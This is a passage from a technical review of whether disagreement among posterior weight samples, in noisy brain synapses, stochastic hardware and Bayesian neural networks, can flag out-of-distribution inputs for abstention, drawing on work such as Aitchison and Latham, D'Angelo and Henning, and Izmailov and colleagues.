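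dθ_i = b [∂/∂θ_i log p_S(θ) + ∂/∂θ_i log p_N(x | θ)] dt + √(2b) dW_i

Here p_S is the prior over parameters, which can, for example, favor sparse connections. The likelihood p_N(x | θ) is high when the network's internal model fits the inputs x. The learning rate b sets how fast the parameters change, and W_i is Brownian motion, a random walk with Gaussian steps.

The two gradients add up to the gradient of the log posterior, so together they push the parameters towards more probable settings, while the noise spreads them out again. If many networks follow this rule and f(θ) is their density at θ, the gradient carries them along each axis at a rate of b f ∂log p*/∂θ_i, where p* is the posterior. The noise carries them from denser to sparser regions at a rate of b ∂f/∂θ_i. When f equals p*, the two rates are equal, because p* ∂log p*/∂θ_i = ∂p*/∂θ_i. The opposing flows then cancel everywhere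 and the density stops changing. A single network that runs for long enough visits each region of weight settings in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

The result depends on the strength of the noise. For a single parameter whose posterior is Gaussian with variance s², the rule gives a long-run variance of s². If the noise term is √(2bT) instead of √(2b), the long-run variance is T s². Kappel and colleagues call T the temperature and suggest that the brain adjusts it to its stage of development, its surroundings and its behavior. At any temperature other than 1, the network samples a flattened or sharpened version of the posterior, and a threshold on the spread would have to change with the temperature. The exact rule also requires each synapse to keep track of all past inputs. In their simulations, Kappel and colleagues use only the current input, multiplied by the number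 of inputs, and acknowledge that this does not guarantee convergence to the correct posterior.

For judging a single input, the speed of the drift matters more than either of these complications. One listed source of the noise is the turnover of proteins in the synapse, which takes hours to days. The weights hardly change during a glance at a picture, so the brain answers from one weight sample. With only one sample, mutual information is zero for every input, because the average prediction is the same as the individual prediction. A brain that relied on drift alone would have to see the same picture again over several days to find out that its answers disagree. Slow sampling could still help with exploration over many decisions, as in Gal and Ghahramani's reinforcement-learning program.

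### A new weight at every spike

Aitchison and Latham (2015), in *Synaptic sampling*, place the randomness in the individual spike. Their hypothesis is a pair of equations:

PSP mean = E[w_i | training data]

PSP variance = Var[w_i | training data]

The weight w_i is the strength of synapse i at which the circuit would work best. The brain has too little data to determine it. Aitchison and Latham estimate that, even with a generous million bits of sensory information per second, collecting one bit for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses would take 30 years.

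Their example is a person deciding whether to jump over a puddle. A neuron predicts the landing point as y = w·x + γη, where x is a spike pattern representing the state of the world and γη is a little remaining noise. If x is a plausible state given the sensory input, and w is a plausible weight setting given past experience, then y is a draw from the distribution of landing points given everything the brain has observed. A wide spread is a reason to walk around the puddle, which is effectively an abstention rule.

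Because every spike uses freshly sampled weights, the spread in y can build up while the person is still looking. In the simulations in *Probabilistic Synapses* (Aitchison, Pouget and Latham, 2014), the median input cell fires once per second, so it is more likely than not to stay silent for half a second. A usable estimate of the spread would therefore need many cells or a longer look. The spread also combines variation in the state of the world with variation in the weights, since both change from draw to draw, so a puddle in fog and an unfamiliar kind of puddle could produce the same spread. In this respect it resembles predictive entropy more than mutual information.

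The hypothesis requires synapses to store a variance as well as a mean. Aitchison and colleagues derive a learning rule for both from Bayes' theorem:

Δm_i ≈ (s_i² / s_δ²) x_i δ − (1/τ)(m_i − m_prior)

Δs_i² ≈ −(s_i² / s_δ²) x_i² s_i² − (2/τ)(s_i² − s_prior²)

The mean m_i moves in proportion to the error signal δ, and s_δ² measures how noisy that signal is. The learning rate is s_i² / s_δ², so a synapse with a large variance changes more. Each incoming spike (x_i = 1) lowers the variance. The last term in each equation slowly returns the synapse to its prior, on the assumption that the best weight changes over time. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) presents a very similar learning rule for artificial networks.

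In the earlier two-input example, this kind of noise would behave like exact regression, not like dropout. It would stay large at (0, 1) and shrink at (1, 0) as examples accumulate, until the return to the prior balances the effect of new spikes.

In simulations, the stored uncertainty was roughly right. The true weight fell inside the 95 percent interval 95 percent of the time in supervised learning with a continuous error signal, 94 percent with a binary signal, 89 percent in reinforcement learning and 87 percent in unsupervised learning. But the model matches the size of real PSP variability partly because Aitchison and colleagues chose τ to make the two roughly agree. For supervised learning, τ was about 15 minutes. A synapse that received no input for 50 minutes would then lose about 95 percent of what it had learned, which is hard to reconcile with memories that last for years.

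### Evidence from recordings

The theory predicts that normalized variability, the variance of the PSP divided by its mean, should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the sending cell's firing rate, because each spike is an opportunity to learn. Aitchison and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing recordings from mouse visual cortex. Other researchers had estimated the cells' firing rates in living animals and later measured the same cells' PSPs in tissue outside the body. On logarithmic axes the predicted slope is −0.5. The measured slope was −0.62, significantly different from zero (p < 0.003) but not from −0.5 (p = 0.57). Aitchison and colleagues also considered the most obvious confounding factor, the calcium indicator used to estimate firing rates. Cells with more indicator might appear to fire more often while releasing transmitter less reliably, but this would produce a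 positive slope.

Normalized variability should also predict how much a synapse changes when it learns. This prediction was untested in 2014, but in 2015 Aitchison and Latham examined existing data on long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense stimulation. With one common protocol, at 50 Hz, more variable synapses strengthened more (p < 0.001, one-sided). The relationship was weaker when they combined protocols at 40, 50 and 100 Hz (p < 0.05). They could not use ordinary regression because the data contained an outlier and the scatter increased with variability, so the significance depends on a statistical model built for the purpose. The 2014 paper had argued that the proper test requires living animals, since the theory assumes a constant stream of spikes and most cells in isolated tissue are silent.

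A third prediction is that variance should be proportional to the mean across synapses, and this holds roughly. But it follows from simple physiology as well. If a synapse has n vesicles of transmitter, releases each with probability r, and each adds q to the voltage, then

mean = n r q, variance = n r (1 − r) q²

The ratio of variance to mean is (1 − r) q, so synapses that differ only in n have a variance exactly proportional to their mean, with no inference involved. The same formula may also explain the plasticity result. A synapse with r close to 1 has little variability and can hardly become more reliable, so it may have less room to strengthen.

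### The energy alternative

Reliable synapses use more energy than unreliable ones. In *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy efficient synapses*, Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) asked what pattern of variability would appear if the brain simply saved energy. They considered four processes that use this energy: pumping out calcium, making vesicle membrane, maintaining the filaments that hold vesicles in place, and transporting the vesicles. With the mean PSP held fixed, the energy each process uses grows as σ^(−ρ) when the standard deviation σ shrinks, with ρ equal to 1/2, 2/3, 4/3 or 2.

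They then trained networks to classify handwritten digits by minimizing the sum of the classification error, a penalty on large weights and one of these reliability costs. Each synapse had its own trainable mean and noise level. The objective did not include a posterior, but the trained networks showed both patterns that had supported synaptic sampling: synapses with more active inputs varied less, and those with higher learning rates varied more.

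A short calculation shows why. Suppose the classification cost curves upwards around the best value of a weight, with curvature H. Noise of variance σ² then adds about ½Hσ² to the expected cost. Adding c σ^(−ρ) for reliability and minimizing the total gives

σ² = (cρ / H)^(2/(2+ρ))

If we treat the weights as independent, the posterior variance is proportional to 1/H. The posterior variance and the energy-efficient variance therefore both fall as H rises, and H is large for synapses that matter to the task, which tend to have active inputs. The agreement is only approximate. If one synapse has 100 times the curvature of another, its posterior variance is 100 times smaller, but its energy-efficient variance is only about 40 times smaller for ρ = 1/2 and 10 times smaller for ρ = 2. The match would be exact if the cost were −log σ instead of a power law. This logarithmic cost is the entropy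 term of variational inference, and Malkin and colleagues prove that the biological costs are bounds on it.

Aitchison and Latham had themselves raised a version of this alternative in 2015. They suggested that PSP variance might be proportional to posterior variance rather than equal to it, because keeping variability low is worthwhile only when the right weight is known precisely. Testing this would require measuring the constant of proportionality, which takes an extremely detailed description of a neuron and its inputs. The constant hardly matters for abstention because it doesn't change the ranking of inputs, but a power of 0.5 or 0.8 compresses the differences between synapses and can reorder the inputs.

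Malkin and colleagues consider it decisive whether later stages of the brain use the variability or ignore it. An experiment might raise the variability of certain synapses without changing their mean strength, then offer the animal a small, safe reward for declining to answer. If the brain treats the variability as uncertainty, the animal should decline more often. Its accuracy would have to stay the same, since an animal that makes more mistakes may lose confidence for that reason alone. Until someone runs such an experiment, the recordings support a link between variability and how much a synapse has learned, but not the claim that brains act on the variability.

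### What independent noise cannot represent

Even if every synapse has the right variance, the spread of the network's outputs can be wrong, because synapses produce their noise independently. Suppose a linear unit has two inputs, a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1, and all 100 training examples have x = (1, 1). These examples determine the sum of the two weights precisely but give no information about their difference. In the exact posterior, each weight has a variance of about 0.50 and the two have a correlation of −0.99, so if one is larger than expected, the other is almost certainly smaller by about the same amount.

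These errors cancel at (1, 1), where the exact variance is about 0.01, and add up at (1, −1), where the variance is 2. With independent noise of variances s_1² and s_2², the output variance is s_1² x_1² + s_2² x_2². Squaring removes the signs of the inputs, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same output variance whatever the size of the noise.

Synaptic sampling in its exact form would match each weight's marginal posterior variance. Mean-field variational inference, the standard method for Bayesian neural networks with independent Gaussian weights, approximates the posterior with the independent distribution closest to it in KL divergence. In this example, it gives each weight a variance of 1/101.

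| Input | Exact variance | Independent noise, each weight's own posterior variance | Mean-field inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training input | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| (1, −1) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Matching each weight's variance overestimates the variance at the training input by a factor of about 100. Mean-field inference gets the training input nearly right but underestimates the variance at (1, −1) by a factor of 100. Firing rates can't be negative, so a more realistic case for a brain is (1, 0), where one of two inputs that always fired together has fallen silent. The exact variance there is 50 times as large as at the training input, but both kinds of independent noise make it half as large. A rule that abstains when the spread is large would therefore abstain on the training input before it abstained on (1, 0).

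Aitchison and colleagues' simulations could not reveal this problem in supervised learning, because their input cells fired independently, which leaves little correlation between the weights. Malkin and colleagues' comparison could not reveal it either, because their reference posterior was itself a mean-field fit.

Independence also limits the uncertainty in a gap between two clusters of training data. Take a network with one layer of ReLU units, whose outputs h_j(x) feed into a final sum through weights with independent variances s_j². The noise in those final weights contributes

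Var(ŷ) = Σ_j s_j² h_j(x)²

Each h_j is a convex, nonnegative function of the input, so its square is convex, and so is the sum. Along a line segment, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two endpoint values. The variance between two familiar inputs therefore never exceeds the larger of the variances at those inputs, however far apart they are. The last-layer variance of dropout has the same form, which is consistent with the flat intervals that Djupskås and colleagues found in gaps. However, their networks had two hidden layers, where h_j need not be convex. Noise in earlier layers can also add spread, so the argument does not establish this bound for deep networks.

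One way to avoid the limit is to give different inputs different synapses. McKee, Crandell and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Synaptic Failure Enables Sampling from Posterior Predictive Distributions in the Brain*, simulated a network that predicts one number from another. It has 81 input neurons and 81 output neurons, each responding to a narrow range of values. The only randomness is that synapses sometimes fail to transmit.

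The failure rate of a synapse depends on its history. Let a_j count how often output neuron j has been active together with a given input neuron, and let a_* be the total count for that input neuron over all outputs. The synapse then transmits with probability

φ_j = (a_j a_* + a_j) / (a_j a_* + a_*)

If an input neuron has been active once with each of two outputs, φ is 0.75 and transmission fails 25 percent of the time. After 100 times with each, φ is 0.995 and the failure rate is 0.5 percent. McKee and colleagues chose the formula for φ so that the mean and variance of the transmitted weight match those of a Dirichlet distribution, which is the exact posterior for a simplified version of the network. A second set of transmission probabilities reproduces the randomness of the outcome itself, and multiplying the two sets of probabilities covers both kinds of uncertainty.

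In one simulation, the training inputs took only the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The network's predictions clustered around the right values for these inputs, but spread evenly over all possible outputs for inputs between them or outside the training range. An abstention rule needs this behavior, and it appears even though the synapses fail independently, because an unfamiliar value activates input neurons whose synapses are untrained. However, the network grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions. Covering three dimensions as finely would take 81³, or about 530,000, input neurons. McKee and colleagues also set the learning rate to enlarge the weight variances for the demonstration, so the size of the spread has no particular meaning.

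Their simulation comes closest to testing the rule, but they did not set a threshold or count false alarms and misses. Kappel and colleagues argue that sampling helps a network generalize to new experiences, which is a different aim from recognizing when an input is too unfamiliar to answer. The recordings are of single synapses and involve no judgment by the animal. None of these results shows a brain, or a model of one, abstaining on novel inputs at a known error rate.

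### Chips that use their own noise

Engineers have a practical reason to imitate noisy synapses. A conventional chip suppresses the random fluctuations of its components, then uses time and energy to compute random numbers. Several groups have tried to use the fluctuations directly, but they differ in where they introduce the noise.

In an early model, Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2016) simulated "blank-out" synapses, which ignore each incoming spike with a fixed probability (*Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*). Dutta, Detorakis and colleagues (2022) designed a circuit for such synapses in *Neural sampling machine with stochastic synapse allows brain-like learning and inference*. The circuit stores each weight in a ferroelectric transistor, which keeps the conductance set by a voltage pulse, and connects the transistor to a switch that turns on at random.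 Two later designs use magnetic tunnel junctions, thin stacks whose electrical resistance depends on the direction of magnetization. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) obtain random weights from the jitter of a boundary between two magnetic regions (*Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics*). Zheng, Liu and Yang (2026) use a junction's random switching to vary a neuron's firing threshold (*Device Stochasticity Directly Implements Bayesian Sampling in Spiking Neurons*).

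| Design | Where the noise sits | Does training shape it? | What ran on real devices | Test on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neftci and colleagues | Masks on connections | No, fixed probability | Nothing, software only | None reported |
| Dutta and colleagues | Masks on connections | No, the device sets the odds | Single weight cells and switches | Rotated digits, simulated |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights | Yes, mean and spread | A source of random values for a simulated network | None in the main article |
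| Zheng and colleagues | Neuron thresholds | Yes in software, only the mean on the device | One junction, reused for every neuron | Digits against clothing, in software |

In the network of Neftci and colleagues, a generative model of digits and their labels, blank-out noise makes the neurons move among states that are probable under the model. The variability therefore concerns the state of the world given one fixed set of weights, whereas a posterior over weights describes uncertainty about the weights themselves. The simulated network's error rate fell with longer sampling, from about 13 percent after 50 milliseconds to a minimum of 4.2 percent after about 250 milliseconds.

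Blank-out noise can prevent the runaway confidence that comes merely from large inputs. For a neuron that fires when its summed input is positive, the probability of firing depends on the mean of the sum divided by its standard deviation. If the neuron has no bias term, multiplying all inputs by ten multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the probability stays the same. For the same reason, the neuron is no less certain about an extreme input than about a familiar one that points in the same direction.

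Dutta and colleagues measured 17 of their random switches and up to 2,000 switching cycles, and found that the switching odds matched those of a simple random mask. They put a model of the measured behavior into a simulated network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, which classified 98.25 percent of handwritten digits correctly. Training does not change the switches' odds, but it can change the size of each neuron's signal relative to the noise.

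To test uncertainty estimates, Dutta and colleagues repeated Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration, rotating the digits 1 and 2 in steps of six degrees and running 100 passes on each image. The entropy of the prediction stayed at zero while the label was right and rose when it was wrong, whereas an ordinary network remained certain throughout. Two rotated digits are too few to estimate a miss rate. The switch may also cause a problem that software does not have. Dutta and colleagues describe its threshold voltage as wandering and gradually returning to its mean, so consecutive readings may be similar. If they are, 100 passes in quick succession provide less information than 100 independent ones, and the measured disagreement between passes may be too small.

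Wang and colleagues' device is closest to the Bayesian networks of machine learning. They trained a network in software by variational inference, giving every weight a mean and a standard deviation. On the device, the position of the magnetic boundary sets the mean and a voltage sets the standard deviation. They collected 5,000 readings at each of several settings, confirmed that they followed a Gaussian distribution, and fed them into a simulated network in place of computed random numbers. The network classified 78.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy on images from the classes it was trained on.

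They rate the random-number unit ten million times better than a conventional circuit on a measure that multiplies area, time and energy. The advantage is smaller for the whole classifier, which uses about 25 times less energy and a fifth of the area at comparable speed. This reduces the resources needed to run many passes but doesn't improve what the passes represent, because the weights vary independently, as in mean-field inference. The network therefore has the same blindness to (1, −1).

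Of the four groups, only Zheng and colleagues report a standard OOD score. They trained several versions of a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and used handwritten digits as OOD inputs, with predictive entropy as the score. The version with fixed thresholds and no noise had an AUROC of 0.790. Drawing thresholds at random from an untrained distribution raised it to 0.837, and training the mean and variance of the thresholds raised it to 0.841. Untrained noise therefore accounts for more than 90 percent of the improvement, though Zheng and colleagues caution that the differences among the noisy versions are not statistically established. A mean-field network scored 0.806, though it classified the clothing more accurately, at 89.1 against 87.3 percent. They ran it without the method's usual calibration step.

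The small effect of training the noise is some evidence against the first premise. If the score worked because the noise sampled a posterior, a distribution fitted to the data should do clearly better than an arbitrary one. With threshold noise, the score may work for another reason. In a single neuron, this noise adds the same variance whether the input is familiar or not, and it changes the outcome only when the summed input is close to the threshold. The network's answers therefore vary on inputs that put many neurons near their thresholds. Digits may be such inputs for a network trained on clothing, but other unfamiliar inputs could leave every neuron far from its threshold and produce the same answer each time.

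The test on a real device was much smaller. Zheng and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden neurons and ran it on 100 handwritten digits, using one physical junction for all the neurons in turn while a computer did the arithmetic. The device and the software version both classified 87 of the 100 images correctly. But the experiment matched only the midpoint of each neuron's switching curve to the trained threshold, and for some neurons the width was wrong. As they point out, such a mismatch can change the network's confidence without changing the predicted class. An abstention threshold calibrated in software would therefore need to be recalibrated on the chip, and perhaps on each chip separately, since junctions differ.

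## Whether an exact posterior would disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Dropout masks and independent synaptic noise both misrepresent the posterior. Sampling from the exact posterior would fix this, but the abstention rule would still need the second premise, that weight settings which agree on familiar inputs give clearly different answers on OOD inputs. Bayes' theorem does not guarantee this. It determines how data change the probabilities of the hypotheses the prior allows, but how much those hypotheses differ away from the data depends on the prior.

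D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a thought experiment in which the prior allows only two functions, g and h, which give different outputs at every input. The training data are generated by g and cover a limited range of inputs. After enough examples, the posterior puts almost all its probability on g, so functions sampled from it almost never disagree, even at inputs far outside that range.

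Very few examples are needed. If the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1, and g and h differ by 1 at the training inputs, each example adds 0.5 on average to the log odds in favor of g. After 20 examples the typical odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If π is the probability of g, the variance of the output at an input x is π(1 − π)(g(x) − h(x))², which is now about 0.00005 wherever the functions differ by 1. The posterior's near-certainty is justified, since there is nothing left to learn, but a rule that abstains when the spread is large would accept practically any input.

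### Priors over functions

A neural network can represent far more than two functions. Its architecture and the prior on its weights together imply a probability distribution over functions, called the function-space prior. For very wide networks this prior has a simple form. Take a network with one hidden layer of H units,

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j h_j(x),

where h_j(x) is the output of hidden unit j. The bias b has prior variance σ_b², and each output weight v_j has an independent prior with mean zero and variance σ_w²/H. If the units' own weights are independent too, the sum has H independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as H grows, so the network becomes a Gaussian process. Its covariance function, or kernel, is

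k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(x) h(x′)],

where the average runs over the random weights of a hidden unit. Radford Neal showed this in 1996, and later work extended it to deeper networks layer by layer.

In regression, a Gaussian process has an exact formula for the posterior variance at a new input x*:

Var f(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here K contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, k* contains those between x* and each training input, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the prior variance at x*, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The formula does not contain the training labels, so with a fixed kernel the disagreement depends only on where the training inputs lie, and surprising labels do not increase it.

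With a single noiseless observation at x₁, the formula becomes k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁). The squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which gives a prior variance of 1 everywhere. After one observation at 0, the variance rises with distance from that point, as the abstention rule needs, from 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.63 at 1 and 0.9999 at 3.

The linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ does the opposite. It describes functions f(x) = wx, where w has a prior variance of 1. One observation at x = 1 fixes w, the only weight, so the posterior variance is x² − x²/1 = 0 at every input, and posterior samples agree as completely at x = 1,000,000 as at x = 1.

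A wide ReLU network shares features of both. If it has one input, one hidden layer and no biases, its kernel is proportional to xx′ when the inputs have the same sign and is zero otherwise. One noiseless observation at 1 therefore removes all the variance at every positive input and none at any negative input. Biases let the function bend at points other than zero. In the table below, the ReLU network's hidden weights and biases have variance 1, and its output weights are scaled to give a prior variance of 1 + x². All three models have noiseless observations at −2 and 2.

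| Kernel | Prior variance at 0 | Posterior variance at 0 | Prior variance at 6 | Posterior variance at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| ReLU with biases | 1 | 0.39 | 37 | 2.91 |

Exact inference in the ReLU network leaves extra disagreement in the gap at 0, whereas Djupskås and colleagues found that dropout variance did not rise in a gap. But the ranking of inputs by variance can still be wrong. Adding one observation at 6, with a noise variance of 1, lowers the posterior variance to 0.74 at 6 and 0.25 at 0. The variance is then about three times as high at 6, which is now a training input, as at 0, which is still unfamiliar.

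### The kernels of common architectures

D'Angelo and Henning applied the variance formula to points from two clusters in a plane. With the squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation was low around the clusters and high everywhere else. They explain this by comparison with kernel density estimation, which estimates how common an input is by placing a bump on every training point and adding up the bumps. With this kernel, the posterior variance is a constant minus a weighted sum of such bumps, so it is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data.

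The explanation requires a constant prior variance and a kernel whose value falls with distance. The ReLU kernel has neither property. An infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network also fitted the two clusters, but its uncertainty did not reflect where they were. When the training data formed two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not have high uncertainty at the center or between the rings, where there was no data.

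Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning also sampled finite ones with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding across the landscape of weight settings. The No-U-Turn Sampler is a version of HMC. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network. Networks with cosine units or radial basis functions, whose kernels resemble the squared-exponential one, had high uncertainty away from the clusters. The problem therefore comes from the usual choice of units, and a different architecture can avoid it on simple problems. The prior on the weights also matters. In a one-dimensional test, the same network fitted the data under two different priors but gave very different uncertainty elsewhere.

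In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, an earlier version of this work, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that computational demands limited them to problems with few dimensions. The later paper adds a test on images, in which D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart, with 1,000 training images per pair. Kernels of the squared-exponential type were the most accurate but no longer stood out at detecting OOD images, because some OOD images are closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are. A short length scale therefore leaves some test digits outside the region of low uncertainty, while a long one lets in some OOD images.

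In the same experiments, an infinitely wide ReLU network was much more uncertain about one test digit than about a picture of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning chose the digit with the highest uncertainty and the clothing picture with the lowest, so the pair shows that the uncertainty scores for digits and clothing overlap, but not that they overlap often.

Another response is to choose a desirable function-space prior first and then look for a weight prior that reproduces it. The ridgelet prior, for example, can make a network imitate a chosen Gaussian process, but only on a region of inputs that the user specifies in advance. For OOD detection, that region would have to include the unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on OOD examples, which assumes some advance knowledge of what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

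### Sampling a full-sized network

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, came closest to perfect sampling in a practical image classifier. They ran HMC on a 20-layer network with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using up to 512 specialized processors. Three separate chains produced 720 weight samples and took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. They then tested how well the averaged prediction detected images from CIFAR-100 (similar pictures of other classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

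| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) | AUROC, SVHN (far-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC detected near-OOD images slightly better than the deep ensemble did, and far-OOD images somewhat better. Vastly better sampling therefore improved detection only a little. On far-OOD images, HMC was far behind two specialized detectors that need no posterior: ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, the feature-distance score from Li and colleagues' test with dogs.

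The experiment's score was the top probability of the averaged prediction, which can be low because the samples disagree or because every sample is unsure in the same way, so a low score alone does not show disagreement.

The samples may also have been imperfect. A standard diagnostic found little difference between the chains for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on test images, but some individual weights clearly had different distributions in different chains. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reexamined the samples and found that the chains differed in accuracy by up to 8 percent on some kinds of corrupted image. The chains' predictions therefore agreed less on unusual inputs, which are the ones that matter for abstention.

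### More data and less disagreement

Li and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even to a perfect sampler with unlimited computing power. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior narrows, and with unlimited data it collapses onto a single model. All samples then agree on every input, including inputs from other distributions, so low epistemic uncertainty cannot mean that an input is familiar. Li and colleagues conclude that estimating epistemic uncertainty and detecting OOD inputs are different problems.

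They illustrate this with the last-layer method of *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. A network trained on ImageNet supplied fixed features, and only the final layer, which separated airplanes, dogs and trucks, had uncertain weights. They used the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centered on the best-fitting weights, with its width set by the curvature of the posterior. As the number of training images grew, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection worsened toward that of a single network.

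In a two-class model, the difference between the two logits has a mean and a standard deviation that both grow in proportion to distance far from the data along a fixed direction in feature space, so their ratio stays constant. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, 97.7 percent of the weight samples favor one class however far away the input is, and the averaged probability approaches 0.977. Averaging therefore prevents the rise in confidence toward 1 that Hein and colleagues proved. With 100 times as much data covering that direction, however, the standard deviation is about ten times smaller and the ratio is about 20. Practically every sample then favors the same class, and the averaged probability is again close to 1.

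Unlimited data leads to complete agreement for the two functions in the thought experiment, for the linear kernel and for a final layer whose training features vary in every direction, but not when some weights have no effect on the training outputs. In the ReLU network of the earlier table, some hidden units output zero for every input between −2 and 2 but a positive number at 6. Data from that interval cannot inform their output weights, which keep their prior distribution. These units alone contribute a variance of about 0.21 at x = 6, and more examples from the interval do not reduce it.

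D'Angelo and Henning similarly observe, in general terms, that disagreement may persist outside the region the training distribution covers, even with unlimited training data. They question whether such uncertainty should still be called epistemic, since more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. An abstention rule requires lasting disagreement, whatever the uncertainty is called.

Even with a flexible model, samples from an exact posterior may agree on unfamiliar inputs. The squared-exponential kernel allows infinitely many kinds of function, but all of them are so smooth that knowing one exactly on a short interval determines it everywhere. One noiseless observation at 0 leaves a variance of 0.9999 at a distance of 3. With ten noiseless observations close to 0, the variance there falls to about 0.41, and with twenty it falls to about 0.001. Noise makes the variance fall far more slowly,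 because the prediction depends on tiny differences between neighboring outputs, which noise obscures. The kernel exp(−|x − x′|) allows jagged functions. If all the training inputs lie on one side of a new input, at a distance of 3 or more, the variance stays above 0.997 however many there are. A richer model class or a better prior can therefore answer Li and colleagues, but only if it leaves the function free to change outside the data.

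Another problem with the objection is that disagreement can shrink without making the ranking of inputs worse. If more data divide the variance by the same factor at every input, the order of the inputs stays the same, and a user can lower the threshold to match. The order can change when inputs are ranked by the top probability of the averaged prediction, because averaging has less effect as the samples come to agree. Li and colleagues plot this top probability, so the decline they show may not apply equally to mutual information.

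Raina and Schmah (2025) provide some evidence on this question in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained mean-field networks on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits and drew 500 weight samples from each. The OOD inputs were pictures of clothing and three sets of characters from other writing systems or typefaces. The table gives the average AUROC over these four sets.

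| Training images | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Softmax entropy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.468 |
| 1,000 | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.733 |
| 5,000 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.794 |

Mutual information became a better detector as the data increased, contrary to the trend in the last-layer experiment, probably because disagreement on familiar digits fell faster than disagreement on other images. But the advantage over an ordinary network shrank from about 0.40 to 0.16, which fits Li and colleagues' weaker claim that modeling uncertainty about the weights helps less when data are plentiful. The results do not settle what an exact posterior would do, because five thousand images are far from unlimited data and mean-field networks have the errors that come from independent noise.

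Raina and Schmah's experiment on CIFAR-10 gave less favorable results. They trained on 5,000 images with a Gaussian prior based on weights from an ImageNet network. Mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.912 for predictive entropy and 0.905 for an ordinary fine-tuned network. They attribute the low score to the choice of prior. The Bayesian network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (88.0 against 86.1 percent), so a prior can help with familiar inputs and still make disagreement between samples a poor signal of unfamiliar ones. The best scores in both experiments used the averaged logits instead of the spread between samples.

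Li and colleagues have a stronger case when the training task itself would make most posterior samples agree. They trained a small network to separate cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It confidently labeled many of them as trucks, and its confidence scores for these dogs overlapped completely with those for real trucks. Every plausible weight setting has to separate the same two classes. If the features that do this best are ones that dogs share with trucks, most posterior samples will classify a dog as a truck, and a better sampler would produce the same agreement. Unlike the last-layer method, full posterior sampling lets the features vary, but the training labels do not favor variation that would single out dogs.

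Their broader tests used the confidence of single networks. Across 14 image classifiers and three OOD datasets, a threshold on the top softmax probability, set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, missed an average of 66.5 percent of OOD images. Familiar photographs that contained several objects were also hard to separate from OOD images, with an AUROC of about 0.6. This second result is stronger evidence against predictive entropy than against mutual information, because mutual information ignores ambiguity that all the weight samples share.

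### Disagreement and generalization

D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalization and high uncertainty on OOD inputs can conflict. They fitted a periodic curve with a squared-exponential kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared error on held-out points, 0.014 against 0.029, though the margins of error were wide. Its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the range of the data.

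This confidence is a fault only if the pattern stops outside the training range, because the samples will then agree on a wrong answer. If the pattern continues, the model is right there and should not abstain. Any assumption that lets a model predict beyond its data also reduces disagreement there, which is harmful when the assumption is false.

The opposite choice, a prior that leaves weights free wherever the data don't constrain them, also has a drawback. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) examines why HMC networks do badly on familiar objects whose appearance has changed. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the 20-layer HMC network was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On the most heavily pixelated images, the HMC network labeled 44 percent correctly and the conventional network 69 percent,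 although a person could still recognize the objects.

Their explanation starts with pixels near the edge of handwritten-digit images, which are black in every training picture. Like the brightness weight in the cat-and-dog example, the first-layer weights on these pixels keep their prior distribution in the posterior, while weight decay in conventional training shrinks them to zero. When noise lights up such a pixel, it has no effect on the conventional network's output, but each posterior sample multiplies the pixel's value by a random number and passes the result on.

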